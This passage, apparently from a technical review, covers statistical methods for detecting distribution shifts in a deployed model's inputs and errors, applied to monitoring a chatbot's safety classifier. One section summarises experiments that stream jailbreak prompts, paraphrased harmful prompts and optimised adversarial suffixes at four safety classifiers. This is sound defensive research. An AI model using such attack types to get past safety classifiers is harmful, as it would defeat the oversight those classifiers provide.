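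Being able to check a test at any time reduces its power. *Anytime Validity is Free* (2025) gives an example with 100 normal observations whose mean has shifted by 0.3 standard deviations. An ordinary z-test at the end detects the shift with 91% probability, while the usual sequential test detects it with 79% probability, even though it may raise an alarm at any of the 100 steps. The threshold of 1/α is conservative when monitoring has an end date. *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* (2026) therefore simulates the wealth of a related family of tests without a shift and uses the results to calibrate the alarm boundary.

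The larger problem for a monitor is running out of reference data. Each pair uses up one reference prompt, so the company's 200 prompts would last an hour, and 30 days of monitoring would require 144,000. If the company reuses prompts, later pairs are no longer independent of earlier ones and the proof fails.

### Bands that hold at all times

Howard and Ramdas (2019), in *Sequential estimation of quantiles with applications to best-arm identification and A/B testing*, construct a band around the empirical distribution function of a stream that contains the true function at all times simultaneously with probability 1 − α. An ordinary band for t observations has a width proportional to 1/√t, but its guarantee holds at one time only. The width of the time-uniform band shrinks like √(log log t / t). The extra factor of √(log log t) grows very slowly, since log log t rises only from 2.2 to 2.9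 as t increases from ten thousand to a hundred million.

To test for a shift, the company can draw this band around the prompts since launch and an ordinary band around the reference. It raises an alarm when the two bands no longer overlap at some score. The reference doesn't grow, so the company can reuse its band at every check without weakening the guarantee. With half of the 5% false-alarm probability assigned to it, that band extends 0.105 on either side of the curve for 200 reference scores. A shift with a smaller gap than this will usually go undetected however long the stream runs.

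The test also reacts slowly to late shifts, because the prompts since launch include all the normal ones from before the shift. If the first 10,000 prompts are normal and the next 500 are shifted, the shifted prompts make up less than 5% of the total. As Shekhar and Ramdas point out, such tests also need observations with a natural order, so they work on scores or single coordinates but not on whole embeddings.

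### Conformal test martingales

A conformal test martingale bets on ranks. For each new score, the program computes the share of all scores so far, including the reference sample, that are higher, and breaks ties at random. This share is the conformal p-value. If the data are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the observations is equally likely, the p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, multiply the wealth by

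1 + ε(p − 0.5),

with ε equal to −1, 0 or 1. If only 5% of earlier scores are higher than the new one, p is about 0.05, and a gambler who bet on small p-values (ε = −1) multiplies the wealth by 1.45. A fixed random scheme moves the wealth between the three bets. Ville's inequality again bounds the chance of ever reaching 1/α.

Unlike the pairing method, this one doesn't use up the reference sample. But each new score joins the pool that later scores are compared with, so after a shift the pool gradually fills with shifted scores, as a moving reference does. If the gambler's wealth hasn't reached 20 by the time new scores no longer look unusual, the method may never raise an alarm.

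Prinster and colleagues also introduced a weighted form, which gives earlier observations unequal weights so that the p-values stay uniform under a shift the monitor has modeled correctly. In their system, a standard martingale tracks the inputs. When it grows, a second martingale starts to weight its calibration data to match the new inputs. This second martingale raises an alarm only if the relation between inputs and correct answers has changed or the weights do not describe the new inputs well. It needs correct answers, so a chatbot company without labels could run only the first.

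At an anytime false-alarm rate of 1%, the weighted martingale took 116 to 190 inputs on average to raise an alarm on three tabular datasets where that relation changed. A sequential test that tracked the error rate of the model's prediction intervals took 537 to 803. The unweighted martingale was just as fast as the weighted one, so the benefit of weighting is fewer unnecessary alarms.

The guarantee for the weighted form requires correct weights and also assumes that each new observation is independent of the order of the earlier ones, given their values. Prinster and colleagues added this assumption when they corrected their original theorem, which a counterexample with three observations disproves. As a shortcut, the system freezes the calibration set once the weighting starts, but the theorem's proof that the p-values are independent relies on a set that keeps growing.

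### What a frozen reference does to the guarantee

If the reference sample is frozen, its sampling error will eventually cause a false alarm. Suppose a gambler bets on whether the next score lies above the sample's median. Half of all normal prompts should score above it, but the median of n scores isn't exact, so the true share typically differs from 50% by 0.5/√n, or 3.5 percentage points for n = 200. A gambler who learns to exploit this error gains about 1/(2n) in log wealth per prompt and reaches a wealth of 20, which raises the alarm, after roughly 6n prompts. That takes 1,200 prompts, or six hours, with 200 reference scores, and 25 days with 20,000. Learning the error takes additional time.

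Leong acknowledges this gap, presenting the false-alarm rate as measured rather than proven because the betting test reuses one frozen reference. The measured rate was at most 1%, but the simulated normal streams were redrawn from the same 500 reference scores. The reference therefore matched those streams' distribution exactly, so the simulation leaves out the error in the reference that causes the problem.

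There are at least two ways to restore a guarantee. Shaer and colleagues proposed the first in 2026, and *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) builds on it. This method taxes each of the gambler's bets by the largest plausible error of the reference. With n reference scores, a band of width √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) covers that error with probability 1 − δ. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is then at most α + (1 − α)δ, or 9.75% if α and δ are both 5%. With 200 reference scores and δ = 5%, the band is 0.096, so the wealth tends to grow only if the average rank of new scores moves by more than that. For normally distributed scores, this rules out detecting shifts smaller than about a third of a standard deviation.

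The second way is to calculate exactly how the ranks depend on each other. Four reference scores divide the line into five slots, and the first new score is equally likely to fall into each. Suppose it falls into the top slot. That is evidence that the slot is wide, so the next score falls there with probability 2/6 instead of 1/5. Kuang and Xia prove the general rule. With n reference scores, the probability that new score number t falls into slot j is

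(1 + number of earlier new scores in slot j) / (n + t).

A bet that is fair under this rule gives an exact bound of α on the probability of ever raising a false alarm, with no penalty. On corrupted photographs with only 30 reference images, the test based on this bet reached 80% detection after 23 images. The test with the penalty needed 3,757, and a conformal martingale with a growing pool needed 61. With 1,000 reference scores, the advantage over the test with the penalty was only 10% to 23%.

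Their experiments also showed that bets on the average rank, like the CvM statistic, are poor at detecting changes in spread. These bets had almost no power when the standard deviation rose by half and the mean stayed the same. Bets on the distance from the median detected this change almost every time. Splitting the wealth between the two kinds of bet worked for both shifts in the mean and changes in spread, with a small loss of performance.

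No method can get around the limited information in the reference itself. If the mean of a normal distribution moves by μ standard deviations, Kuang and Xia show that any test with a guarantee for all distributions has a power of at most

Φ(√n × |μ| − 1.645)

at the 5% level, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. With 200 reference scores and a shift of 0.1 standard deviations, this is 41%, even if the company monitors the stream forever. With 1,000 it is 94%. An endless stream reveals the new distribution completely, but it adds nothing to what the company knows about the old one.

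They also prove that no such test can keep the false-alarm rate below α for every reference sample and still have useful power. The 5% is therefore an average over the reference samples the company might have drawn. If the company runs ten monitors on the same reference sample, an unlucky draw can raise the false-alarm rate of all ten.

### Shifts that come late

A gambler usually loses money while nothing has shifted. In the example with pairs, suppose 25% of both kinds of score are above 0.3. The expected wealth stays at 1, but only because of rare lucky streaks. The log wealth typically falls by 0.054 per pair, because a gain of 50% followed by a loss of 50% leaves 75% of the money. After 1,000 normal pairs, the log wealth is about −54. If the shift comes then, the gambler needs about 310 pairs, instead of 16, to reach a wealth of 20.

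A gambler who learns to bet less during normal periods loses less, but a long normal period can still delay detection. Liu and colleagues measured about a ninefold increase in the taxed test's median delay when the shift came after 4,000 normal inputs. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that the delay of a standard conformal martingale can grow in proportion to the length of the normal period.

Both papers solve this by restarting. A new gambler starts at every input with a small part of the initial wealth. The gambler who starts at input k could receive 1/(k(k + 1)), so that the shares add up to 1 and Ville's inequality still applies to the total. The gambler who starts right after 1,000 normal pairs has about a millionth of the initial wealth, but hasn't lost any of it. In the example, that gambler needs about 91 pairs to bring the total to 20. After 100,000 normal pairs, the restarted version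 needs about 140 pairs, while the single gambler needs about 29,000.

In simulations by Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, restarting shortened the delay by a factor of up to about 350. This comparison overstates the benefit of restarting, because the method without restarts used one aggressive bet throughout and typically lost about 65% of its wealth on every normal observation. Liu and colleagues compared restarting with methods that learn when to bet less, and found that it detected shifts two to five times faster after 4,000 to 8,000 normal inputs. They also prove that if the chance of ever raising a false alarm has to stay below α, the delay must grow at least with the logarithm of the time before the shift.

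A company that accepts an occasional false alarm can avoid even this slowdown by giving every new gambler a full unit of wealth. The gamblers' combined wealth is then no longer a fair game, but raising an alarm when it reaches γ still guarantees an expected run of at least γ inputs before a false alarm. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas show that the detection delay can then stay proportional to the logarithm of γ, however long the stream was normal before the shift.

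## Telling harmful shifts from harmless ones

A true alarm shows that the inputs have changed, but the chatbot company wants to know whether its classifier now makes more mistakes.

### From a changed distribution to a worse model

The error rate is an average over the kinds of prompt in the traffic, so its change has two parts:

change in error rate = Σ (new share − old share) × old error rate + Σ new share × (new error rate − old error rate),

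where each sum runs over the kinds of prompt. A two-sample test on the inputs can detect new shares, but its data contain no error rates. To get from an alarm to "the classifier is worse", the company needs four premises:

1. The shares have really changed, so the alarm is not false.
2. They have changed by enough to matter.
3. The kinds of prompt that have grown have higher error rates than those that have shrunk.
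4. Error rates within each kind have not fallen enough to make up for this.

The third premise can easily fail. Suppose the classifier's errors depend on the topic, and compare two windows with the reference sample.

| | Error rate | Reference | Window A | Window B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 2% | 50% | 20% | 80% |
| Schoolwork | 5% | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| Medicine | 20% | 10% | 40% | 10% |
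| *Overall error rate* | | *5.0%* | *10.4%* | *4.1%* |

In windows A and B, 30% of the traffic has moved from one topic to another, but the error rate doubles in A and falls in B. Real shifts in MNIST and COIL-100 also did not harm the classifier, contrary to the third premise.

A classifier can also get worse without triggering an alarm. The ban on a chemical changed only the second sum, a change that no test on inputs can detect. A small change in the shares can also make the classifier much worse. Suppose 1% of prompts are normally unsafe and the classifier catches 80% of them. Then a new wording that it always misses appears in 2% of prompts, all of them unsafe. The classifier now catches only 26% of unsafe prompts, but the gap between the old and new score distributions is at most 0.02. Even with a very large reference sample, the KS test needs about 4,600 prompts to detect a gap of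 that size.

### A million inputs on each side

The second premise gets weaker as the samples grow. With a million inputs on each side, the KS threshold at the 5% level is

1.358 × √(2/1,000,000) = 0.0019,

so a gap of 0.002 is significant, with a p-value of about 0.04. For normally distributed scores, moving the mean by 0.005 standard deviations produces a gap that small. Two real populations are hardly ever identical, so with enough data a test will nearly always raise an alarm.

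Kamulete (2022), in *Test for non-negligible adverse shifts*, complains that tests for dataset shift in general are sensitive to minor differences even when the reference sample covers the new inputs adequately and the model still predicts well. Mougan Navarro adds that tests on single features are independent of the model's performance. They would give the same result whether the model ignores the feature or relies on it.

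### The KS distance as an effect size

One remedy is to report D, with a margin of error, next to the p-value. If D is 0.002 on classifier scores, the share of blocked prompts has moved by at most 0.2 percentage points.

D also limits the change in the error rate if the scores are calibrated both before and after the shift, so that, for example, 30% of prompts with a score of 0.3 are unsafe. With a cutoff of 0.5, the chance of a mistake at score s is then the smaller of s and 1 − s. This function rises from 0 to 0.5 and falls back to 0, a total movement of 1. The average of a function can't change by more than D times its total movement, so the error rate can't change by more than D. But a shift may well ruin the calibration, as happened after the chemical ban, when the error rate rose by ten points even though D was zero.

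The KS statistic D has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a shift raises or lowers a model's error rate. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulate two overlapping classes and a classifier that is optimal when 25% of cases belong to the second class. In their setup, the error rate is 12.7%. It rises to 16.7% if the second class grows to 40% of cases and falls to 8.7% if that class shrinks to 10%. In both cases, the KS distance between the original and shifted distributions of the classifier's score is 0.10.

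The company can also change the null hypothesis from "no difference" to "a gap of at most τ", where τ is the largest gap it will tolerate. A simple, cautious version reuses the taxed betting test's margin for sampling error, √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) for n scores. The monitor calculates this margin for each of the two samples with δ = 2.5%, adds both margins to τ, and raises an alarm if D exceeds the total.

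| Scores on each side | Alarm for any difference | Alarm for a gap above 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.136 | 0.259 |
| 10,000 | 0.019 | 0.080 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0019 | 0.053 |

As the samples grow, the second threshold approaches 0.05 instead of zero. Shuffling can't produce this threshold, because it simulates a stream with no difference at all. The same margins can also support the conclusion that a shift is small, which a non-significant result does not. If D plus both margins is below 0.05, the company can be 95% confident that the true gap is also below 0.05. This requires at least 3,500 scores in each sample.

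### Does a larger distance mean worse performance?

To choose τ, the company needs to know how much performance it loses at a given distance. In *Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring Distribution Shift in Machine Learning*, Tonguz and Taschin (2025) measured this for a reinforcement learning agent that controls traffic lights at a simulated intersection. They trained the agent on traffic recorded in Orem, Utah, between 7 and 8 in the morning, then tested it on other hours of the same day. The distance compares how vehicles are distributed over eight groups of movements, such as left turns from one road.

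| Hour | Distance from training traffic | Vehicles that got through | Average travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–8 am | 0 | 98% | 74 s |
| 9–10 am | 0.032 | 89% | 221 s |
| 2–3 pm | 0.067 | 70% | 315 s |
| 5–6 pm | 0.069 | 66% | 635 s |

Performance falls as the distance grows, but travel times in the last two rows differ by a factor of two even though the distances are almost the same. The hours also differ in the total number of vehicles, so Tonguz and Taschin varied distance and vehicle numbers separately in 91 artificial scenarios. On average, an extra 0.02 of distance lengthened travel time by 42%, and an extra 500 vehicles per hour lengthened it by 76%. They suggest that a transport department could stop using the agent at a distance of 0.04, where travel time roughly doubles.

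That threshold shouldn't be carried over to other systems. Tonguz and Taschin's formula takes the largest difference in any single group's share, whereas the usual KS distance is the largest gap between cumulative curves. Their formula also doesn't show how much the other groups changed. In the scenario with a distance of 0.02, the absolute differences over all eight groups add up to about 12 percentage points, out of a possible 16, so most of the groups' shares had changed. A change of 0.02 in only two groups would give the same distance but might do much less harm. When Tonguz and Taschin kept the shares fixed and changed only the number of vehicles, the distance stayed at zero, but performance fell both above and below the training volume.

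The study supports using the distance for one model and one kind of shift at a time. Engineers can simulate shifts of increasing size on labeled data, measure the loss and set τ accordingly.

### Variation that the engineers expect

Some shifts recur every day. Suppose 20% of the chatbot's daytime prompts and 60% of its evening prompts are about schoolwork. A reference sample with equal numbers of daytime and evening prompts then has a schoolwork share of 40%. Every evening window differs from the reference by 20 percentage points, which is enough to raise an alarm. But if the daytime share doubles to 40%, the daytime window matches the reference share and the test is unlikely to raise an alarm.

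One fix, keeping a separate reference sample for each hour, leaves about eight prompts per sample when there are 200 in total. It also works poorly when the context is itself a mixture, such as the proportions of several customer groups.

Cobb and Van Looveren (2022), in *Context-Aware Drift Detection*, attach a context to each input and test the null hypothesis that, for every context in the test window, the inputs have the same distribution as reference inputs with that context. Their method sets aside some of the window's contexts, for example a quarter. For each of these, it computes a version of MMD that gives most of the weight to pairs of inputs with similar contexts, and it then averages the results. If the context is time of day, an evening prompt is compared mainly with other evening prompts.

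To compute the p-value, the program fits a classifier that estimates, from the context alone, the probability that an input belongs to the window. It then reassigns every input at random with that probability, so simulated versions of an evening window still consist mostly of evening prompts. Ordinary shuffling would give the wrong p-value because it would move daytime prompts into that window.

In simulations, the method kept its false-alarm rate when the contexts in the window became narrower or split into separate clusters, while even a slight narrowing made conventional tests unreliable. Cobb and Van Looveren also tried it on photographs in six broad categories, using the model's predictions as the context, so that the test allowed some categories to become more common but not to change in content. The method had more power than ordinary MMD when the content of one or two categories changed,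 and about the same power when three or more did.

The method requires overlap, meaning every context in the test window must also occur in the reference sample. A customer group new to the chatbot has no reference inputs to compare with. The company would have to check the classifier on that group's prompts and add them to the reference before the test could treat the group as normal.

The engineers also have to decide which changes to permit, and an expected change may still be harmful. If they permit changes in topic by making it the context, the test raises no alarm on window A, although the error rate has doubled. Koch and colleagues' retinal model, whose sensitivity varied widely between ethnic groups, would have the same problem if its engineers permitted changes in the mix of patients.

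### Harm as disagreement between classifiers

*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) introduces Detectron, which looks for inputs whose classification the training data do not determine. It trains new classifiers to agree with the original one on the training data but disagree with it on as many of the new inputs as possible. A classifier can do both if the new inputs lie outside the region that the training data cover, but if they resemble the training data, it can't disagree on them without also getting training examples wrong.

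Agreement on the training examples outweighs disagreement on the new prompts. With 20 new prompts, each agreement earns 1 point and each disagreement earns 1/21, so even 20 disagreements earn less than one agreement. The classifier therefore disagrees only where doing so doesn't reduce its agreement on the training examples. The program trains up to five such classifiers in turn, each on the new prompts where the earlier ones could not disagree, and measures the share of new prompts on which at least one classifier disagreed. To set the threshold, it repeats the procedure 100 times on fresh samples from the reference distribution and uses the 95th percentile of the resulting shares. A second version uses a KS test to compare the uncertainty of the classifiers' combined predictions on new and reference inputs.

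Detectron assumes that the relation between inputs and correct answers stays the same. It also needs the original training data and must train again for every window. Ginsberg and colleagues warn that it may miss harmful shifts if the original type of model is too simple for the task.

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) replaces the repeated training with random draws. Its method, D3M, gives the model a last layer that produces a probability distribution over outputs instead of a single output. For each window, D3M draws many sets of predictions from this layer and records the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the model's usual predictions. It raises an alarm if this rate is unusually high compared with windows of held-out reference data. D3M requires no training data during monitoring.

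The table shows how often each method detected three shifts known to reduce accuracy: newly collected photographs (CIFAR-10.1), tissue slides from other hospitals (Camelyon17) and heart patients from other hospitals.

| Method | Photographs, 10 inputs | 50 | Slides, 10 inputs | 50 | Heart patients, 10 inputs | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS on the model's outputs | 7% | 12% | 16% | 87% | 13% | 46% |
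| Detectron, disagreement | 37% | 83% | 97% | 96% | 24% | 82% |
| Detectron, uncertainty | 35% | 92% | 97% | 100% | 45% | 100% |
| D3M | 40% | 74% | 89% | 99% | 38% | 69% |

Both methods need far fewer inputs than KS on the outputs. The comparison favors D3M, because Nguyen and colleagues allowed 10% false alarms in their D3M tests, while the other rows, from Ginsberg and colleagues, allow 5%. D3M's results also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points for 50 heart patients.

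A method with high power against harmful shifts may also raise alarms on harmless ones. Ginsberg and colleagues didn't test Detectron for this, since they calibrated it on data without any shift and all three of their test cases were harmful. Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on a harmless shift, using hospital records and a model that predicts death within 14 days. They trained the model on data from before 2018 and monitored it in half-year periods after that. Its performance hardly fell, and D3M raised few alarms, at a lower rate than the rival methods. When they trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52 and mixed in other age groups, performance fell clearly and D3M detected the shift about as well as the best rivals.

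This is better evidence, but it comes from one dataset, and D3M's theoretical guarantees depend on assumptions about the shift. Disagreement also measures what the training data do not determine. If the correct answers change for familiar inputs, as with the chemical ban, there is no reason to expect the alternative classifiers to disagree more than before.

### Alarms only for stranger inputs

Kamulete's method, D-SOS, makes the two-sample comparison one-sided. It replaces the null hypothesis that the two samples are equal with the null hypothesis that the new sample is not substantively worse than the reference.

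D-SOS first gives each input an outlier score, which is higher for stranger inputs. It then compares the share of inputs scoring above a threshold in the two samples, using many thresholds with different weights. For example, 10% of reference prompts might score above one threshold and 1% above a stricter one, compared with 16% and 5% of the new prompts. D-SOS treats these increases as evidence of an adverse shift. If traffic narrows to ordinary programming questions, fewer prompts score above each threshold and D-SOS raises no alarm, whereas a standard two-sample test would eventually detect the change.

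The user defines "worse" by choosing the outlier score, which can be a proxy for predictive performance, such as the model's uncertainty. The test separates harmful shifts from harmless ones only as well as this score tracks the classifier's errors. A score based on how unusual a prompt is may track them poorly, because the classifier may get an unusual prompt right and misclassify one that resembles thousands of training examples. Podkopaev and Ramdas also object that D-SOS is designed for a single test, so a company that runs it every hour needs to correct for repeated testing.

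### Tracking the errors themselves

Podkopaev and Ramdas avoid proxies by monitoring the model's loss, such as its error rate. They raise an alarm only if

L_t > U + ε,

where U is an upper confidence bound on the error rate in the reference data, L_t is a lower bound on the average error rate since launch, and ε is the increase that the company tolerates. The lower bound holds at all times simultaneously, like the bands described earlier. The two bounds fail with a total probability of at most δ, so the chance of ever raising an alarm without a harmful increase is also at most δ.

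Suppose the classifier misclassified 5% of 1,000 labeled reference prompts. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, puts the true error rate below 9.3% with 97.5% confidence. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the monitor raises an alarm only when the lower confidence bound on the live error rate exceeds 14.3%. Podkopaev and Ramdas use tighter bounds that adapt to the variance of the errors. In their main simulation, the margin for 1,000 examples is about 2.5 points.

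The method allows any kind of shift, including a change in the correct answers. It requires a bounded loss, independent observations and true labels for at least some of the inputs, although the labels may arrive late.

In one experiment, a network trained on clean handwritten digits was tested on digits distorted by motion blur, zigzag lines or a shift of position. Only the shift of position consistently raised the error rate by more than the tolerated 10 percentage points, although it looks the least harmful to a person. In another experiment, three strengths of fog were added to photographs, and the model gave a set of candidate answers for each photograph. Only the thickest fog consistently reduced how often the set contained the correct answer by more than 5 points. With enough images, an ordinary two-sample test on the pixels would have raised an alarm for every one of these distortions.

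This test reacts slowly to late changes, as does the test that compares all prompts since launch with the reference. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) treats the problem as finding a change point. The more the shift increases the loss, the shorter the detection delay.

Labeling is the main expense. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reduces this expense by using a second model to label most of the inputs and a small set of true labels to correct for that model's mistakes. Suppose the second model's labels imply an error rate of 12% on the unlabeled prompts. On the labeled prompts, they imply 11%, but the true rate is 15%. The corrected estimate is 12 + (15 − 11) = 16%. This estimate is right on average however bad the second model is, though a better model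 makes it more precise.

Zhang and colleagues monitored a small language model that answered questions, with one true label and 15 unlabeled questions at each step. They made the questions harder from step 200, and the average error rate passed the tolerated level at step 280. A monitor using only the true labels raised an alarm at about step 530. With the second model, the alarm came between steps 450 and 509, depending on how good that model was. This gain is moderate. The setup also allowed a total false-alarm probability of 25%, which is high for a deployed system.

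Their image experiment also included a label-free risk monitor, which never raised an alarm during the test, although the error rate had exceeded the limit. Such monitors can have guarantees too, but only under assumptions about the model's calibration, which are hard to check without labels.

### Input alarms and measured performance in chest X-rays

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* retrospectively compares the two kinds of monitoring on 239,235 chest X-rays from before and after the emergence of COVID-19 at a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario. A classifier checked the images for 14 conditions. According to Badea and colleagues' summary, drift signals from the images and from the classifier's outputs can react differently from its aggregate performance.

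This natural shift in a large clinical dataset is stronger evidence than artificial noise that an input alarm does not measure accuracy. An alarm without a drop in aggregate performance may still be useful, because an average can hide a local problem. If accuracy fell by 7 percentage points for one of 14 conditions and stayed the same for the rest, the average over the conditions would fall by only half a point.

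### The case for plain tests

Plain two-sample tests remain useful because they need no labels and can raise an alarm before anyone can measure the damage. Cobb and Van Looveren add that any change in the features could make the model worse, which is one reason engineers commonly monitor the features alone.

Window A shows how much time this can save. Suppose one of the 768 embedding coordinates separates medical prompts from the rest, so its distribution shifts by 0.3. With a large reference sample and the Bonferroni correction, the KS test detects the completed shift after about 57 prompts, or 17 minutes at 200 prompts an hour. If labels take a week to arrive, the classifier handles 33,600 prompts before the first label and makes about 1,800 more mistakes than it would have at its old error rate.

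Plain tests also don't require the company to specify the harm in advance. A risk monitor that tracks overall accuracy can miss a decline for a small group of users, and Detectron can miss a change that its type of model can't represent.

The tests also raise alarms over harmless changes, such as a new mix of ordinary prompts, and staff who see many of these alarms may start to ignore them. The company can limit the problem by using an alarm to decide when to pay for labels. In window A, getting rush labels for about 130 randomly chosen recent prompts would give the company an 80% chance of confirming that the error rate has risen above 5%. A random sample estimates the overall error rate, whereas Rabanser and colleagues' heuristic of labeling the most unusual inputs is better suited to finding where the errors are.

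## Monitoring the inputs of language models and their safety classifiers

Leong's study tests almost exactly the monitor that the chatbot company wants to run, a KS test that compares a sliding window of a safety classifier's scores with a frozen reference sample. The study covers four classifiers. DeBERTa and Text-Moderation are networks with 86 million parameters each, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma are language models about a hundred times as large.

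### Four classifiers and five kinds of shift

Each stream in the main experiment had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of one kind:

- harmful prompts paraphrased by GPT-4o
- harmful prompts in Singlish
- harmful passages inside long, harmless texts
- real jailbreak prompts, which try to talk a model out of its safety rules, from public collections
- harmful prompts ending in a string of characters that a program had optimized to lower a classifier's score

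Two window lengths, 100 and 200, and 20 random draws of each combination gave 800 runs in total. The reference sample was the first 100 or 200 scores of the stream, matching the window length. To set the alarm threshold, Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams without a shift, noted the largest D in each, and took the 97th percentile of these maxima. Each run also had a control stream of 500 harmless prompts.

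Every shifted stream triggered an alarm, but in 68 runs the first alarm came before the shift. The control stream triggered an alarm in 45 runs, including seven of those 68. The remaining 694 runs (86.8%) detected the shift without a false alarm.

The early alarms would be a nuisance in practice. The monitor could not raise an alarm until it had received twice the window length in prompts, so it was active for 300 prompts before the shift with the short window and for 100 with the long one. Over all 800 runs, it raised 68 early alarms in 160,000 prompts, or about one in every 2,400. At that rate, the chatbot company, which receives 4,800 prompts a day, would get about two false alarms a day.

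The table shows the mean detection delay in prompts for the 694 clean detections, averaged over both window lengths.

| Classifier | Paraphrases | Singlish | Long texts | Jailbreaks | Optimized strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28 | 32 | 25 | 24 | 37 |
| Text-Moderation | 35 | 33 | 30 | 25 | 25 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 70 | 94 | 47 | 42 | 28 |
| ShieldGemma | 86 | 83 | 44 | 28 | 28 |

The shortest of these delays are close to the minimum possible. In a related experiment with DeBERTa, the threshold for a window of 100 was 0.292. Even if every new score were higher than every old one, the expected gap would take 30 new prompts to reach that threshold, although chance differences already in the window can trigger the alarm slightly earlier. With the longest delay, 94 prompts, new prompts made up nearly all of a window of 100, or almost half of a window of 200, before the gap became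 large enough. Llama Guard's scores for the Singlish prompts must therefore have overlapped heavily with its scores for harmless ones.

Which inputs are hardest to detect also depends on the classifier. Optimized strings took the longest to detect with DeBERTa but were the quickest with Llama Guard. Paraphrases were among the slowest for the two large models, while DeBERTa's monitor detected them after 28 prompts. A company that replaces its classifier therefore has to measure the monitor's delays again. The overall importance of this interaction between input type and classifier is uncertain. It accounts for 19% of the variation in delay among the clean detections, but only 2% to 3% if the excluded runs are assigned long delays. Leong describes the latter analysis as a stress test with an artificial convention.

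### What these alarms respond to

A classifier that works well should score harmful prompts very differently from the harmless reference, so a quick alarm may only mean that it correctly classified the shifted prompts as harmful. A score monitor does not react to inputs with ordinary scores, whatever they contain. The benchmark therefore measures how fast the test detects a large change in scores, not whether the classifier had become less accurate.

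Three of the five shifts also don't fully match their names. The program gave the classifiers only the first 1,000 characters of each text, which left out the harmful passage in 200 of the 300 long texts. That column therefore measures how quickly the monitor detects the harmless text around the passage. Among the examples that Leong read, 14% to 20% of the paraphrases and 20% to 30% of the Singlish prompts were refusals by the model asked to write them. In a small rerun, removing the paraphrases that Leong could identify as refusals reduced the delay only from 38.0 to 37.8 prompts for DeBERTa and from 66.6 to 60.8 for Llama Guard.

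The false-alarm rates are weaker evidence than the delays. They ranged from 2.0% of control streams for Text-Moderation to 9.5% for DeBERTa. But every control stream contained the same 500 prompts, and so did one of the 50 calibration streams. The thresholds are also noisy, because the 97th percentile of only 50 maxima depends almost entirely on the two largest. Leong did not test whether that noise explains the differences between classifiers.

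The current version of Leong's single-author paper lists nineteen corrections to the previous one. One concerns the original program, which compared the two cumulative curves on different sides of each jump. This inflated D whenever scores were tied, as safety scores near 0 often are. Leong fixed the error and repeated all 800 runs. Clean detections rose from 693 to 694 and the mean delay hardly changed, so the main result held, but some other claims did not, including one about weak shifts.

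### Weak and slow shifts

In the main experiment, every prompt after the shift came from the new distribution. Leong also simulated streams of 5,000 prompts in which only a fixed share did, and compared KS with two methods that accumulate evidence over time: CUSUM, which keeps a running total, and EWMA, a moving average that gives older inputs less weight.

| Detector | Smallest share detected in at least 80% of streams | Mean delay at that share | Mean delay at a share of 12% |
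|---|---|---|---|
| KS, window of 100 | 20% | 365 prompts | 1,421 prompts (55% detected) |
| CUSUM | 4% | 931 prompts | 88 prompts |
| EWMA | 4% | 917 prompts | 97 prompts |

The difference is large, and CUSUM and EWMA might detect even smaller mixing shares, since 4% was the smallest in the simulation. But the short KS window explains much of the difference. At a mixing share of 4%, the expected gap can't exceed 0.04, even when the old and new scores do not overlap at all. A single KS test at the 5% level, with a large reference sample, needs about 1,150 prompts in its window for a gap of that size to reach the threshold. CUSUM took 931 prompts, so a company that wants to detect weak shifts with KS needs a longer window and will wait about as long as it would with CUSUM.

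The simulation is also simpler than real traffic. Leong drew the shifted scores from a normal distribution fitted to DeBERTa's scores on paraphrases and cut off at 0 and 1. All three detectors started at the moment of the shift, so none had to run on unshifted scores first. Their false-alarm rates differed somewhat, at 8% of unshifted streams for KS, 6% for CUSUM and 4% for EWMA. Leong used only 20 shifted streams for each share.

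KS gave similar results on DeBERTa's real scores for paraphrases. When the share of new prompts rose to 20% over 50 prompts, KS detected the shift in 67% to 87% of streams, depending on how Leong calibrated the threshold. When the share rose to 15%, it detected the shift in 33% to 57%. A betting test that restarts at every prompt did somewhat better on these scores, detecting 93% of shifts at the 20% share and 60% at 15%. But KS did better on simulated shifted scores for Llama Guard, where it detected 97% of shifts at the 20% share and the betting test detected 13%. Leong therefore doesn't claim that the betting test has more power, only that one setting kept its false-alarm rate low for all four classifiers.

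A slower transition delayed the alarm, but by less than the added length of the transition. With DeBERTa and paraphrases, KS took 94 prompts on average to raise an alarm when the transition lasted 50 prompts and 210 when it lasted 200. It missed the shift in one of the ten streams with the longer transition.

Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, tried much slower ramps on Llama Guard 3. After 2,000 ordinary prompt-response pairs, they mixed in pairs from one new category of harm, such as disinformation or fraud, and raised its share steadily from zero to 30% over the next 19,000 pairs. They ran ten such streams for each of ten categories. A KS test on the classifier's scores raised an alarm in all 100 streams, at a median share of 13.4%, and gave no false alarm in 90 streams without a shift.

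On that ramp, the new category's share reaches 13.4% about 8,500 items after the start, by which time roughly 570 items from that category have arrived. Sandoval and Topcu's own monitor estimates from the classifier's internal state how likely each verdict is to be wrong, and raises an alarm when probable errors become more common. It also detected all 100 shifts, at a median share of 11.5%, or about 1,200 items earlier than KS, but it raised false alarms in 14 of the 90 unshifted streams. With a threshold loose enough to allow as many false alarms, KS would presumably have been quicker too. For a company with no access to its classifier's internal state, the plain KS test on scores is a reasonable alternative for detecting shifts, though it can't show which verdicts are wrong.

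### A larger reference can matter more than a better test

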